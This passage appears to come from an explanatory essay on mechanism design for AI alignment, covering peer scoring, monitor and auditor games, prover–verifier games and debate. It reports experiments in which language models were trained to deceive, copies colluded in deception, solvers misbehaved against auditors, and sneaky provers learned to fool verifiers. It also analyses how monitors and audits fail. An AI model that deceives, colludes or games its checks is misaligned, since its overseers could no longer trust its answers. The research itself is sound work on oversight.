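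The effect of the bonus in training depends on its size relative to the rest of the reward. Suppose each agent loses 1 point for every 1,000 words it writes, and working takes 1,000 words. Multiplying both the bonus and the penalty by 10 leaves all the equilibria unchanged. Raising only the bonus, from 2.5 to slightly above 5, removes joint shirking but also changes other decisions. An agent used to write another 1,000 words only if they raised the chance of success by more than 40 percentage points, and now 20 percentage points are enough. Full implementation therefore leads to longer outputs. It may also be impossible if rewards are limited. If a success can earn each agent at most 3 points and the penalty has to stay at 1, no bonus for success alone will rule out joint shirking.

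Unlike the principal in Winter's model, a developer can often read a record of what each agent did. She can then reward an agent for working when its partner is idle, as in k-implementation, and leave the bonus for success at just over 2.5. But someone has to tell from the record whether an agent really worked, and if the agents judge one another, each agent's reward also depends on the others' judgments.

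The computational difficulties remain even when rewards are free. The algorithms for Markov games, like Banihashem and colleagues' methods, need a complete model of the environment. But the hardness results concern the worst cases, and the problem may be easy for a developer who has one target in mind and can see everyone's actions.

She can also give each agent the sum of both agents' rewards. If each bonus is b, an agent that works alone raises the expected total by 0.2 × 2b − 1, which is positive for any b above 2.5. Joint shirking therefore stops being an equilibrium at half the bonus that separate rewards would require. A firm that did this would have to pay every bonus twice.

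## Do AI agents that score one another have only honest equilibria?

Sometimes nobody can tell from the record whether an agent worked or told the truth. A developer might then reward each agent for reports that fit the other agents' reports, so that lying lowers an agent's reward even if the developer never learns the right answer. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) develop this idea for AI agents in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*. In their model, the designer doesn't know what an agent wants, knows or can do. These facts and the agent's beliefs about the other agents make up its type. Each agent reports its type, receives a recommended plan, may learn more about the world, and then acts. The rewards have to make it worthwhile for each agent to report honestly and follow the plan.

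Bergemann and colleagues mostly ask for partial implementation. They leave full implementation to later work and say it could, for example, deter collusion among agents.

The main result on peer scoring assumes that any two types of the same agent hold different beliefs about the other agents' types. The designer can then implement any outcome that the agents are able to produce. When an agent reports type t, the designer treats type t's belief about the others as a forecast and scores it against their reports with a strictly proper scoring rule. An agent that misreports its type submits a forecast it doesn't believe, which lowers its expected score when the others are honest. Rewards for AI agents are numbers rather than money, so the designer can multiply the score by enough to outweigh anything the agent could gain by lying.

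### Two agents and two states

In their example, the state of the world is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In state 1, both agents have type H. In state 0, one agent, chosen with equal probability, has type L and the other has type H. Each agent prefers action 1 in either state. The human gets 1 if both agents' actions match the state and 0 otherwise, so she tells both to take action 1 if both report H, and action 0 otherwise. The reward cancels the agents' preference for action 1 and rules out disobedience, so only the peer score can influence their reports.

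An H agent thinks the other is H with probability 2/3, and an L agent is certain that the other is H. The score is twice the probability that the reported type gives to the other agent's report, minus the sum of that type's squared probabilities. For example, an agent that reports H when the other reports L gets 2 × 1/3 − (4/9 + 1/9) = 1/9. These are all the scores:

| Own report | Other reports H | Other reports L |
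|---|---|---|
| H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| L | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an H agent expects 2/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 1/9 = 5/9 from reporting H and 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 from reporting L. An L agent gets 1 from reporting L and 7/9 from reporting H. Honesty is therefore a strict equilibrium, in which the human always gets 1.

Bergemann and colleagues don't work out the other equilibria, but their numbers are enough to find some. Suppose agent 1 always reports H and agent 2 always reports L, whatever their types. Agent 1 gets 1/9 and would get −1 if it switched. Agent 2 gets 1 and would get 7/9 if it switched, so this is also a strict equilibrium. These reports always lead to action 0, which is right half the time, so the human gets 1/2, the same as if she chose action 0 without asking the agents.

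The next table adds two other ways in which the agents could ignore their types. Scores are averages over the types.

| Behaviour | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Human | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | Yes |
| Agent 1 always H, agent 2 always L | 1/9 | 1 | 1/2 | Yes |
| Each reports H at random with probability 5/6 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | Yes |
| Both always H | 7/9 | 7/9 | 1/2 | No |

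Two copies of a network that can't tell which agent they are would have trouble settling on "always H, always L", but they could still reach the random equilibrium. Scaling up the scores leaves all the equilibria in place. Giving each agent the sum of both scores helped the two workers in Winter's team, but it makes matters worse here. The agents' total is 14/9 if both always report H and 12/9 if both are honest, so a network trained on the total should learn to always report H.

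The reward formula also has a more technical flaw. It gives both agents a reward of minus infinity if either one disobeys, so both disobeying is an equilibrium, because neither can gain by obeying alone. The designer can remove this equilibrium by punishing only the agent that disobeyed.

### Why comparing reports isn't enough

The bad equilibria in this example have a general cause. If agents care only about their rewards, the rewards depend only on the reports, and the number of possible reports is finite, then there is always an equilibrium where the reports contain no information. Without access to their private information, the agents would be playing an ordinary finite game, which has at least one equilibrium if they may randomise. That equilibrium remains one when they can see their information, because an agent's information tells it nothing about what the others will report, so it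 can't gain by using it. Maskin's theorem imposes a similar limit when agents rank the outcomes the same way in every state.

A little outside evidence can rule out the dishonest equilibria. Suppose the human learns the state in a random 5% of cases and fines any agent that reported L when the state was 1. An H agent thinks state 1 has probability 2/3, so if the fine is F, it expects to lose 0.05 × 2/3 × F by reporting L. Reporting L can raise its peer score by at most 2/9, so any fine above 6.67 makes H its best report whatever the other agent does. An L agent knows that the other agent is an H and will report H, so its own best report is L. Honesty is then the only rationalizable behaviour, and honest agents are never fined. The peer score is still useful, because the fine alone gives an L agent no reason to report L.

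Researchers have studied the same problem for two decades as peer prediction. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) describes the original method, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published in 2005. It uses proper scoring rules to reward people for reports that help predict other people's reports, which makes honesty a Nash equilibrium. A website could use it to pay for product reviews that nobody can check. But it can also be an equilibrium for all reviewers to ignore the product and give it five stars. In *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016), Kong, Ligett and Schoenebeck note that honesty typically isn't the equilibrium with the highest expected payment. They show how to change the payments so that it is, when each person has one of two possible signals.

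Another approach has reviewers judge several items and rewards each pair for how often they agree on the same item, minus how often their reports on different items agree. Suppose half of all items are good and each reviewer independently judges 80% of them correctly. Honest reviewers agree on the same item 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time and on different items 50% of the time, so each has an expected reward of 0.18. Reviewers who call everything good agree 100% of the time in both comparisons, so their reward is 0.

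*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) proves that in a mechanism of this type, no equilibrium gives reviewers a higher reward than full effort and honesty, provided that each reviewer treats all their tasks alike. The paper also points out that reviewers get the same reward if they all work hard and then report the opposite of what they found. In the example, good and bad items are equally common, so honest and reversed reports have the same distribution, and no reward based only on the reports could favor honesty over reversal.

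*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Parkes and colleagues, 2016) extends the approach to more than two possible answers. Honest reporting again earns agents at least as much reward as any other equilibrium, and strictly more than reporting without looking at the item. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) explains that the designer has to know which pairs of answers tend to occur together, although Shnayder and colleagues give a version that learns this from many reports.

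In these mechanisms, calling everything good remains an equilibrium, but a fragile one. If the other reviewer never looks at the items, every report earns an average of zero, so a reviewer has no reason to change. If the other reviewer is honest even 1% of the time, honesty earns 0.0018 more than always saying "good". But if the other reviewer gives reversed reports 1% of the time, reversing earns more. Where learners end up may therefore depend on how they start. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) proves that an uninformative equilibrium also exists in a market where agents report one after another, although everyone after the first agent earns nothing in that equilibrium.

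In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025) want to rule out such equilibria among people who compare pairs of responses to train language models. One of their three requirements, Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility, is that reporting without effort must not be an equilibrium. They propose a mechanism called Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they "hope to prove" meets all three. By the argument above, the mechanism will need something besides a comparison of reports, such as a consistency check that a person can't pass without reading the responses.

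### People playing for candy

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser relied on the focal-point defence, and expected people to choose the honest equilibrium. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested this in an online experiment with almost 2,000 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. The players imagined themselves as children visiting one of two houses, chosen at random. One house gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both gave out gummy bears otherwise. Each player secretly received one candy from the chosen house and reported its type. Their pay depended on the other players' reports. Groups of three or four played for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of earlier reports.

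Gao and colleagues tried four payment rules, with about 100 games each. Payments are in dollars.

| Payment if all make the same report | Expected payment if all are honest | Games that reached an uninformative equilibrium | Games that reached the honest one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 for M&M's, 1.20 for gummy bears | 0.91 | About 46% on "M&M's" | About 5% |
| 1.50 for either | 0.98 | 36% on "gummy bears" | Under 4% |
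| 0.80 for either, but not an equilibrium | 0.90 | Under 5% on a 3–1 split, 11% on random reports | None |
| 0.15 for either | 0.50 | Under 2% | None |

The last two rules mostly kept players from settling on the same report, but didn't get them to report honestly. This is a problem for the strategy of making honesty the best-paid equilibrium. Under the last rule, the honest equilibrium paid more than three times as much as uniform reports, but no game reached it. Under the third rule, more than half of the players used a strategy close to random reporting, perhaps because the payment table was hard to understand.

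Another 411 people played alone for a fixed 90 cents per round, and two thirds of them reported honestly throughout. Under three of the four peer-prediction rules, only 15% to 20% of players did. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the solo players saw nobody else's reports and so had no one to imitate. Honesty also took no effort, since the players could already see their candy. A fixed payment gives a reviewer no reason to study a difficult product, and encouraging that effort is one of the main reasons to use peer prediction. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) adds that the original method wasn't designed for repeated play, where coordination is easier. AI training involves many rounds.

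### Language models as peers

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to train and evaluate language models. A model called the expert estimates the probability of one participant's answer, both with and without seeing another participant's answer. The participant whose answer served as the clue is scored by how much it helped:

score = ln P(target's answer | clue) − ln P(target's answer).

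Bergemann and colleagues' designer has to know what every type believes about the others, whereas here the expert supplies the probabilities.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher expected score. This still leaves room for bad equilibria. In the earlier example, where honest reviewers agree 68% of the time, the average score is

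0.68 ln(0.68/0.5) + 0.32 ln(0.32/0.5) ≈ 0.066.

If both reverse their answers and the expert learns to read "no" as "yes", they also get 0.066. If both always give the same answer, they get 0, and neither can get more by changing only its own strategy.

The reversed equilibrium is unlikely in their experiments, because the expert is an existing model that understands English, and they didn't train it to interpret a new code. They fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer score. This second step recovered most of the accuracy lost to the deceptive fine-tuning, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters and the participants had 8 billion. It also worked better than asking a judge with 7 billion parameters to rate the answers directly.

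This is good evidence that the score can favour true answers over the kinds of false answers the models already gave, but weaker evidence about what several models would learn by optimising the score together. The answer pairs were fixed before training, so the model couldn't try a new way of answering and see how it scored.

Qiu and colleagues say that their theorems don't cover collusion, but they report tests with four copies of Llama in which they instructed one, two or three copies to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored lower than the honest copies, while two or three deceivers scored higher. This doesn't prove that deception was an equilibrium, since a deceiver might have scored even higher by switching to honesty. With a 360-million-parameter expert, Qiu and colleagues made that comparison for each participant, holding the other answers fixed. Honesty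 scored higher on average, even when the other three copies were deceptive, so joint deception was not an equilibrium on average for these particular lies and this expert.

### Rewards that use the agents' own aims

Bergemann and colleagues also construct a mechanism with only one equilibrium. Two agents both see a state θ, which is now a number, and each chooses a number as its action. The human wants both actions to equal θ, but agent i prefers θ + b_i, and its loss is the squared distance from that number. The human doesn't know the biases b₁ and b₂, but she knows they lie on a particular downward-sloping curve through zero, so the agents are biased in opposite directions.

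She adds rewards that depend only on the difference between the two actions. The general formula is complicated, but if b₂ = −b₁ it reduces to a penalty for disagreement, equal to

½(1/η − 1)(a₁ − a₂)²

for each agent, where η is a small number she chooses. Let θ be 5, the biases 1 and −1, and η = 0.1. Without the penalty, the agents choose 6 and 4. With it, each agent loses 4.5 times the squared disagreement, and they choose 5.1 and 4.9. If agent 2 chooses 4.9, agent 1 could move closer to its ideal of 6, but the extra disagreement would cost it more than it gains. Smaller values of η bring both actions as close to 5 as the human likes.

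Each agent still wants to be near its own ideal, which moves with θ, so the penalty for disagreement doesn't create many equilibria here, one for each number the agents could agree on. If both chose 8, each would gain by moving down a little. But in the peer-scoring example, the designer cancels the agents' own preferences, and nothing else ties their reports to the facts.

But the single equilibrium is good only if the designer has the right curve. If the biases are actually 1 and 0.5 and she uses the same penalty, the agents choose 5.775 and 5.725. Their choices nearly agree, but both are wrong by about 0.75, the average of their biases.

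Another of their mechanisms puts a weak monitor in charge of a strong actor. The state θ is now a number between 0 and 1. The actor can see θ but has a bias b, so it prefers to choose θ + b. The monitor can see b but not θ, and has its own bias w, so it wants the actor to choose θ + w. The monitor reports a value for b, and the report selects the actor's reward from a menu written by the human. If the report is correct, the reward exactly cancels the actor's bias and the actor chooses θ. A monitor with w = 0.1 would like to report a bias 0.1 too low, because the actor would then choose θ + 0.1.

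The menu prevents this by including two extreme actions, one far above the normal range and one far below it. The human sets the rewards for these actions so that the actor takes the high extreme when the state θ is high if the monitor has understated the actor's bias, and the low extreme when θ is low if the monitor has overstated it. Suppose the extremes are 1.8 and −0.8. If the monitor understates the bias by 0.1, it gets its ideal action when θ is below 0.9, but the actor takes 1.8 when θ is above 0.9. The monitor's average loss rises from 0.01 when it reports honestly to about 0.056.

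Bergemann and colleagues prove that if the human knows an upper limit on the size of w and makes the extremes large enough, honesty is the monitor's only optimal choice. The actor then has only one best action, θ, in almost every state. This is full implementation as long as the actor responds optimally to every reward on the menu. Like the test in Moore and Repullo's mechanism, the threat of an extreme action may fail in training. Once the monitor is honest, the actor never faces a reward meant for another bias, so it may not learn to take the extreme action. The human must also be willing to allow the extreme action if the monitor makes a mistake.

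### Competition among advisers

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove results about every equilibrium of a game between AI providers. Each provider commits to a rule for how its model will converse with a user. The user knows these rules, talks to the models and then chooses an action. The results require some weighted sum of the providers' utilities, plus a constant, to be within ε of the user's utility for every action and state, but no individual provider needs to share her aims.

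Suppose a doctor is choosing between drug A and drug B with advice from two models, one built by each drug's manufacturer. The right drug gives the patient a benefit of 1 and the wrong one gives 0. Each manufacturer's payoff is the patient's benefit, plus 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its own drug. The average of the two payoffs is therefore the patient's benefit plus 0.15, whichever drug she chooses, so the condition holds exactly even though both manufacturers are biased.

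Suppose that in some equilibrium the doctor chooses the wrong drug with probability e. The manufacturers' payoffs then add up to 2(1 − e) + 0.3. If either of them switched to a model that tells her everything, she would always choose the right drug, and the payoffs would add up to 2.3. Since neither manufacturer gains by switching, their equilibrium payoffs must add up to at least 2.3, so e must be zero. The same argument shows that when the condition holds only approximately, the user loses at most 2ε. A good equilibrium also exists, because if both models tell her everything, neither manufacturer alone can change her choice.

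This gives full implementation if the user accepts a loss of 2ε. The result assumes that a single perfectly aligned model could lead her to her best action. Collina and colleagues relax this assumption in a version where she makes small random errors, and drop it in another where she tests every model and then uses only the best one. None of their results help when the providers share a bias. If both manufacturers gained more from any prescription than from advice to rest, no weighting would cancel that preference.

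The experiments mostly test whether the condition is realistic. In one, a prompted language model represented the user and judged 1,000 ethical scenarios, while 100 rewordings of its prompt represented the providers. A weighted combination of the providers matched the user much better than the best single provider did. This case is favourable because all the prompts had the same intent. Survey data provide a harder test, and on a wide range of questions a combination of language models' opinions again matched individual people better than any one model did.

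### A solver and an auditor

In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) train one model to solve problems and another to decide when to check its work. In their basic model, the solver gains something extra from misbehaving, for example by giving a persuasive wrong answer, but loses reward if an audit catches it. The auditor gains by catching misbehaviour but incurs a penalty for each audit and a further penalty if the audited work was good.

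There is no equilibrium in definite actions. If the solver behaves well, the auditor stops checking. The solver then misbehaves, the auditor starts checking again, and the solver goes back to behaving well. The only equilibrium is random. To see what it looks like, let the solver receive 1 normally and −1 if caught, plus 0.5 for misbehaving. Let the auditor receive 1 for a catch, and lose 0.1 per audit and another 0.1 for auditing good work. Agarwal and colleagues' formulas then give

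P(solver behaves well) = (1 − 0.1)/(1 + 0.1) ≈ 82%,
P(audit) = 0.5/(1 − (−1)) = 25%.

Because this is the only equilibrium, requiring every equilibrium to be good is no stricter than requiring one to be. The designer has to decide whether an 18% rate of misbehaviour is acceptable. A harsher penalty for the solver doesn't reduce that rate, since the first formula contains only the auditor's rewards. If the solver gets −9 when caught instead of −1, the audit rate falls to 5% and the solver misbehaves as often as before, so the share of tasks with undetected misbehaviour rises from about 14% to 17%. Raising the auditor's reward for a catch from 1 to 10 cuts misbehaviour to about 2%.

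A designer who can fix the audit rate has a simpler solution. If a program sends a random 30% of answers for checking, good behaviour earns the solver 1 and misbehaviour earns 0.7 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.9, so good behaviour is the solver's only optimal choice. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) takes a similar approach and finds the best audit policies for a designer who expects the agents to settle on the equilibrium that is worst for her. It leaves open how to do this when the audits make errors.

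Agarwal and colleagues want the solver to behave well with almost no audits, but this is not an equilibrium if the solver can gain anything by misbehaving. They also point out that learners generally won't settle at the random equilibrium. They therefore use a controller that keeps changing the rewards during training to hold the two models near the desired behaviour. Because this deliberately keeps the models out of equilibrium, their method doesn't implement a good equilibrium, let alone only good ones.

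They tested it on programming problems with Qwen2.5-7B, the model that Damani and colleagues used. It reduced hallucinations by up to 52% compared with their best baselines, and by 32% on a separate programming benchmark compared with a fixed reward. When they trained the solver alone, the model declined to answer almost everything, and their method avoided this failure. These improvements are useful but depend on the controller. If the developer kept training the models with the last set of rewards, the theory gives no reason to expect the good behaviour to last.

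## Do debate and prover–verifier games have only honest equilibria?

An auditor can punish bad work only if it recognises that the work is bad, which is difficult when the audited system is much more capable than the auditor. A developer can instead require the stronger system to supply an argument that a weaker one can check. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. For example, finding the two prime factors of a huge number may take impossibly long, but any computer can multiply them to confirm the answer.

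*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turns this idea into a game between two networks. A powerful prover sees a claim and sends a message about it. A weaker verifier reads the message and gives a probability that the claim is true. The verifier's reward depends on its accuracy, while the prover's reward rises with that probability, whether or not the claim is true.

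The designer wants the verifier to have two properties, which come from the theory of interactive proofs in computer science:

- Completeness: for every true claim, the prover has a message that convinces the verifier.
- Soundness: no message convinces the verifier of a false claim.

An equilibrium with both properties gives correct verdicts even though the prover is not honest. The prover proves the true claims and also argues for the false ones, without convincing the verifier.

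### Who commits first

The same rewards can produce good or bad equilibria depending on who commits to a policy first. In Anil and colleagues' example, a claim is true or false with equal probability. The prover can reveal the answer by sending 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, or conceal it by always sending 2. The verifier sees only the message. It can accept only the message 1, accept every message, reject every message, or mix these policies. The verifier's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the right answer, and the prover's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the verifier assigns to "true".

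If the prover commits first and reveals the answer, the verifier's best response is to accept only 1. False claims then get a probability of zero, which makes the prover's loss infinite. If the prover conceals the answer, the verifier can do no better than a probability of 1/2, and the prover's loss is only ln 2, or 0.69. So the prover conceals the answer and the verifier learns nothing. A well-calibrated verifier's probabilities average 1/2 here whatever the prover reveals, and with a logarithmic loss, a probability below 1/2 adds more loss than one equally far above 1/2 removes, so the prover prefers a constant 1/2.

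Now suppose the verifier commits first, to accepting only the message 1. The prover can get a true claim accepted by sending 1, but it can't get a false claim accepted. If it proves the true claims, the verifier's loss is zero. An unsound or incomplete policy would leave the verifier with a positive loss after the prover responds, so the verifier would do better to switch to a sound and complete one. Every equilibrium must therefore be sound and complete.

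This argument requires that a sound and complete policy exists. It also assumes that the prover will prove true claims when it can. But if the verifier gives false claims a probability of exactly zero, and the prover chooses its policy before it sees the claim, the prover's average loss is infinite whatever it does with true claims, so it has no reason to prove them. This problem disappears if the verifier never gives a probability below, say, 1%, or if the prover sees the claim before choosing.

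If the prover and verifier commit simultaneously, the sound protocol is an equilibrium, but so is a useless one in which the prover always sends 2 and the verifier answers 1/2 to every message. The prover can't gain by revealing the answer to a verifier that ignores it, and the verifier can't gain by using a message that never changes. Peer scoring has uninformative equilibria for much the same reason. A verifier that commits first avoids the useless equilibrium because the prover will respond to its new policy.

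Anil and colleagues ask whether being an equilibrium is "necessary" for a sound and complete protocol, and whether it is "sufficient". Sufficiency is the full-implementation claim, since it means that every equilibrium is sound and complete. These are their results for all eight possible orders, grouped into four cases:

| Order | Is every sound and complete protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium sound and complete? |
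|---|---|---|
| Prover commits, then verifier, then the claim arrives | No | No |
| Both commit at once, then the claim arrives | Yes | No |
| Verifier commits before the prover and before the claim arrives | Yes | Yes |
| The claim arrives before the verifier commits | No | No |

In the last case, the verifier can simply commit to the right answer for that one claim, which teaches it nothing about checking proofs.

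Anil and colleagues tested the game on 10 × 10 images, each containing a plus sign in one of two colours. The prover argues for one colour, and the verifier can examine only parts of the image, which it chooses with the prover's help. After training, they froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it, which imitates a verifier that commits first. In the best of four runs, the frozen verifier accepted every true claim and rejected almost all false ones, even when an optimiser searched directly for deceptive messages. A verifier trained only with a cooperative prover accepted every false claim.

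### Language models as provers

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the game to language models from the GPT-4 family, using grade-school mathematics problems. One model played either a helpful or a sneaky prover, depending on its prompt. The helpful prover earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that convinced it.

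They prove that when the verifier leads and the provers can write any solution, the equilibria are the complete and sound protocols. Soundness follows because the sneaky prover submits whichever wrong solution the verifier rates highest. If the verifier's loss is zero, it rates that solution at zero, so it must rate every other wrong solution at zero too.

In each round, Kirchner and colleagues trained a fresh verifier on solutions from the earlier provers, then a fresh prover against that verifier. The verifiers became harder to fool. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computing power, none of the attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps after the first round. The game worked badly when the verifier was as large as the prover or 10,000 times smaller.

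They also asked 75 people to judge solutions in at most 45 seconds each. When the model was trained only for correct answers, its solutions became long and eventually unintelligible, and people judged them less accurately. After the game, people could check the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the untrained model's, and more of them were correct, though fewer than after training for correctness alone. People also seemed to find the sneaky prover's later solutions harder to judge, but this evidence is weak because it comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month.

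The theorem was a poor guide to choosing a reward. It assumes that a prover always earns more for a solution that fits its role than for one that doesn't. A reward that met this assumption made training worse, apparently because the two provers developed different styles and the verifier could learn to recognise the style instead of the mistakes. The reward that worked best breaks the assumption by giving a flat penalty to any solution that convinces the verifier less than average.

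### Solving first and explaining afterwards

According to Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kirchner and colleagues' helpful prover reaches 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for training on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". To avoid it, Kim and Lee separate solving from explaining. They first train a solver for correctness and freeze it. A second model, the translator, then rewrites the solver's work in a form the verifier can check. The translator has to keep the solver's answer in its faithful role and argue for a wrong one in its sneaky role.

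They prove that a combination of policies is an equilibrium with the verifier leading exactly when the translator is faithful and the protocol is complete and sound. Completeness now means only that the verifier accepts the translation whenever the solver's answer is correct. They assume that some verifier makes no mistakes and that the translator can write any solution.

The table gives accuracy on 1,024 grade-school problems, with Llama-2-7B as solver and translator and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B as verifier.

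| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, as in Kirchner and colleagues | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the separation preserved accuracy. Kim and Lee ran no human tests, so it is unknown whether the separation made the solutions easier for people to check. They add that the single prover may have done badly partly because it could not reason before writing its proof.

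The theorem also guarantees less than Kirchner and colleagues' theorem. A faithful translator repeats the solver's mistakes, so with this solver a perfect verifier would reject about 43% of the translations. The result is full implementation for a designer who wants checkable answers and accepts getting none when the solver fails.

### Verifiers that make mistakes

Requiring a verifier that never errs is demanding. Interactive proofs in computer science get much of their power from letting the verifier ask random questions and accept a small chance of error. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) point out that Anil and colleagues' result for a verifier that leads fails in both directions once the verifier can randomise and err.

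One reason is that the verifier minimises its average loss, while soundness and completeness concern the worst case. A protocol is usually called valid if its highest probability of rejecting a true claim and its highest probability of accepting a false one add up to less than 1. Suppose half of all claims are false and 1% are of an unusual kind. One verifier judges the ordinary claims perfectly and flips a coin for the unusual ones. Another accepts every true claim and rejects each false one with probability 60%. The first has an average log loss of only 0.007, compared with 0.26 for the second. But only the second is valid, because its worst-case error probabilities add up to 0.4, while the first verifier's add up to 1.

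Hammond and Adam-Day therefore give the verifier a loss equal to the sum of its two worst-case errors. With this loss, and a matching one for the prover, the valid protocols are exactly the approximate equilibria in which the verifier leads. The approximation can be loose, because they choose the tolerance to fit the definition of validity. If the best protocol's errors add up to 0.1, the prover can fall up to 0.9 short of its best response.

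In an equilibrium of this kind, the verifier might accept true claims 70% of the time and false ones up to 60% of the time. This is still useful if the verifier can repeat the exchange with fresh random questions. If it ran about 260 repetitions and accepted a claim only if the claim passed at least 65% of them, the chances of rejecting a true claim and of accepting a false one would each fall to roughly 5%.

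They tested several protocols for checking whether a Python program meets its specification, with GPT-4o as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Protocols that let the verifier question one or two provers over several rounds raised accuracy by around 11% compared with a verifier trained alone. The experiments used average-case training because nobody can measure the worst case over all possible programs.

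### Arguments that nobody can check

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, a second strong system attacks the first one's argument. Suppose a coding model submits a large change to a program. Its opponent objects that one function returns a wrong value, the coding model defends the function step by step, and the opponent disputes a single step. A person then needs to check only that step.

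Debate can fail when a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into hard ones. In an example from Beth Barnes, a debater claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and says that each range contains none. Both debaters can tell from a quick test that the number is not prime, but neither can find the factors, so the honest debater doesn't know which range to challenge. If an argument is split into ten steps at each of six levels, with one false step at each level, an opponent that guesses will find the error on average once in a million debates. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose in experiments with human debaters as well as in theory.

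In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), the prover still breaks its claim into subclaims, but the opponent, now called the estimator, only assigns probabilities to them. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that the assigned probability is too high or too low, and the estimator loses whatever the prover wins. The debate continues with that subclaim until a person judges the last one.

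Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and still give the whole claim a probability of zero, by stating that exactly one of the ten is false. If the prover bets that 90% is too low for one of them, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Its expected gain is zero, so it can't profit without knowing which subclaim is false.

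But a dishonest estimator can treat a correct argument the same way. If all ten subclaims are true, the honest prover gains only 0.1 by betting on one of them, although the estimator is completely wrong about the whole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong. A majority verdict from many drug trials, two thirds of which favour the drug, has ρ = 4, while a proof with ten steps that must all hold has ρ = 10. The 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

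### Does the debate guarantee cover every equilibrium?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use full implementation as their standard. They count a debate protocol as successful if the prover answers almost all questions correctly in every equilibrium. In their analysis, the prover commits first and the estimator responds.

If the debate has d levels below the original claim, let V = 1/ρ^(d+1). They prove two bounds on the prover's average payoff, for a chosen error level ε:

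- An honest prover gets at least (1 − 2ε)V, whatever the estimator does.
- A prover that answers a share γ of questions wrongly gets at most (1 − γ)V + εV against some estimator that is not too much larger than itself.

The honest prover's bound covers only one strategy, so by itself it doesn't show whether a dishonest strategy could do as well. The bound on dishonest provers settles the question because it applies to every strategy the prover might choose. If both sides are within α of their best payoffs, and α is less than εV, the two bounds together imply that γ is less than 5ε. The guarantee therefore covers every approximate equilibrium in which the prover leads.

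The prover can lead in debate because the designer fixes the rules for judging before either side commits, so the judge still moves first. The same order between prover and judge ruined Anil and colleagues' game. Debate is also zero-sum. In any Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game, each player gets the most it could guarantee by committing first, so if neither side randomizes, the guarantee from leading also holds when both sides move at the same time. Anil and colleagues' useless equilibrium can persist because their game is not zero-sum, and both sides would gain from proofs of true claims.

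These conditions are hard to meet. For all but a fraction εV of questions, the prover must be able to answer every subclaim in some stable argument. With ρ = 4, three levels and ε = 0.01, V is 1/256. The prover then answers more than 95% of questions correctly, but only if training brings both sides within 0.00004 of their best payoffs and no more than about one question in 25,600 lacks such an argument. Any argument with q parts is stable for ρ = q, but the payoffs then become so small that debate saves little compared with checking everything.

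When no suitable argument exists, the lower bound on honesty no longer holds, and an equilibrium may contain wrong answers. The upper bound still holds, so a developer can treat a payoff close to V as a sign that the prover is usually right. But a prover may also get a high payoff against a weak estimator, so this works only if the estimator is close to its best response. Even then, the result is about averages and doesn't establish whether the answer in a particular debate is correct.

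### From the theorems to training

Training two networks does not automatically reproduce the order of moves that a theorem assumes. The leader has to choose its policy based on how the follower will respond, so each update to the leader should account for that response. Hammond and Adam-Day describe a method for this, but it requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives that is far too large to compute for a big network. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee of finding the equilibrium efficiently. In their early rounds, the sneaky prover eventually wrote wrong solutions that convinced the verifier as much as the helpful prover's correct ones did.

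Training can also reach a good result that the equilibrium analysis doesn't guarantee. In a smoothed version of their three-message example, Anil and colleagues prove that gradient descent finds the sound protocol if the verifier learns much faster than the prover and the prover treats the verifier as fixed. As long as the prover sometimes proves true claims, message 1 is more convincing than message 2, so the prover learns to send 1 whenever it can. The prover then sends message 2 mostly for false claims, and the verifier learns to reject it. If the prover's updates instead account for how the verifier will respond, training ends with useless messages.

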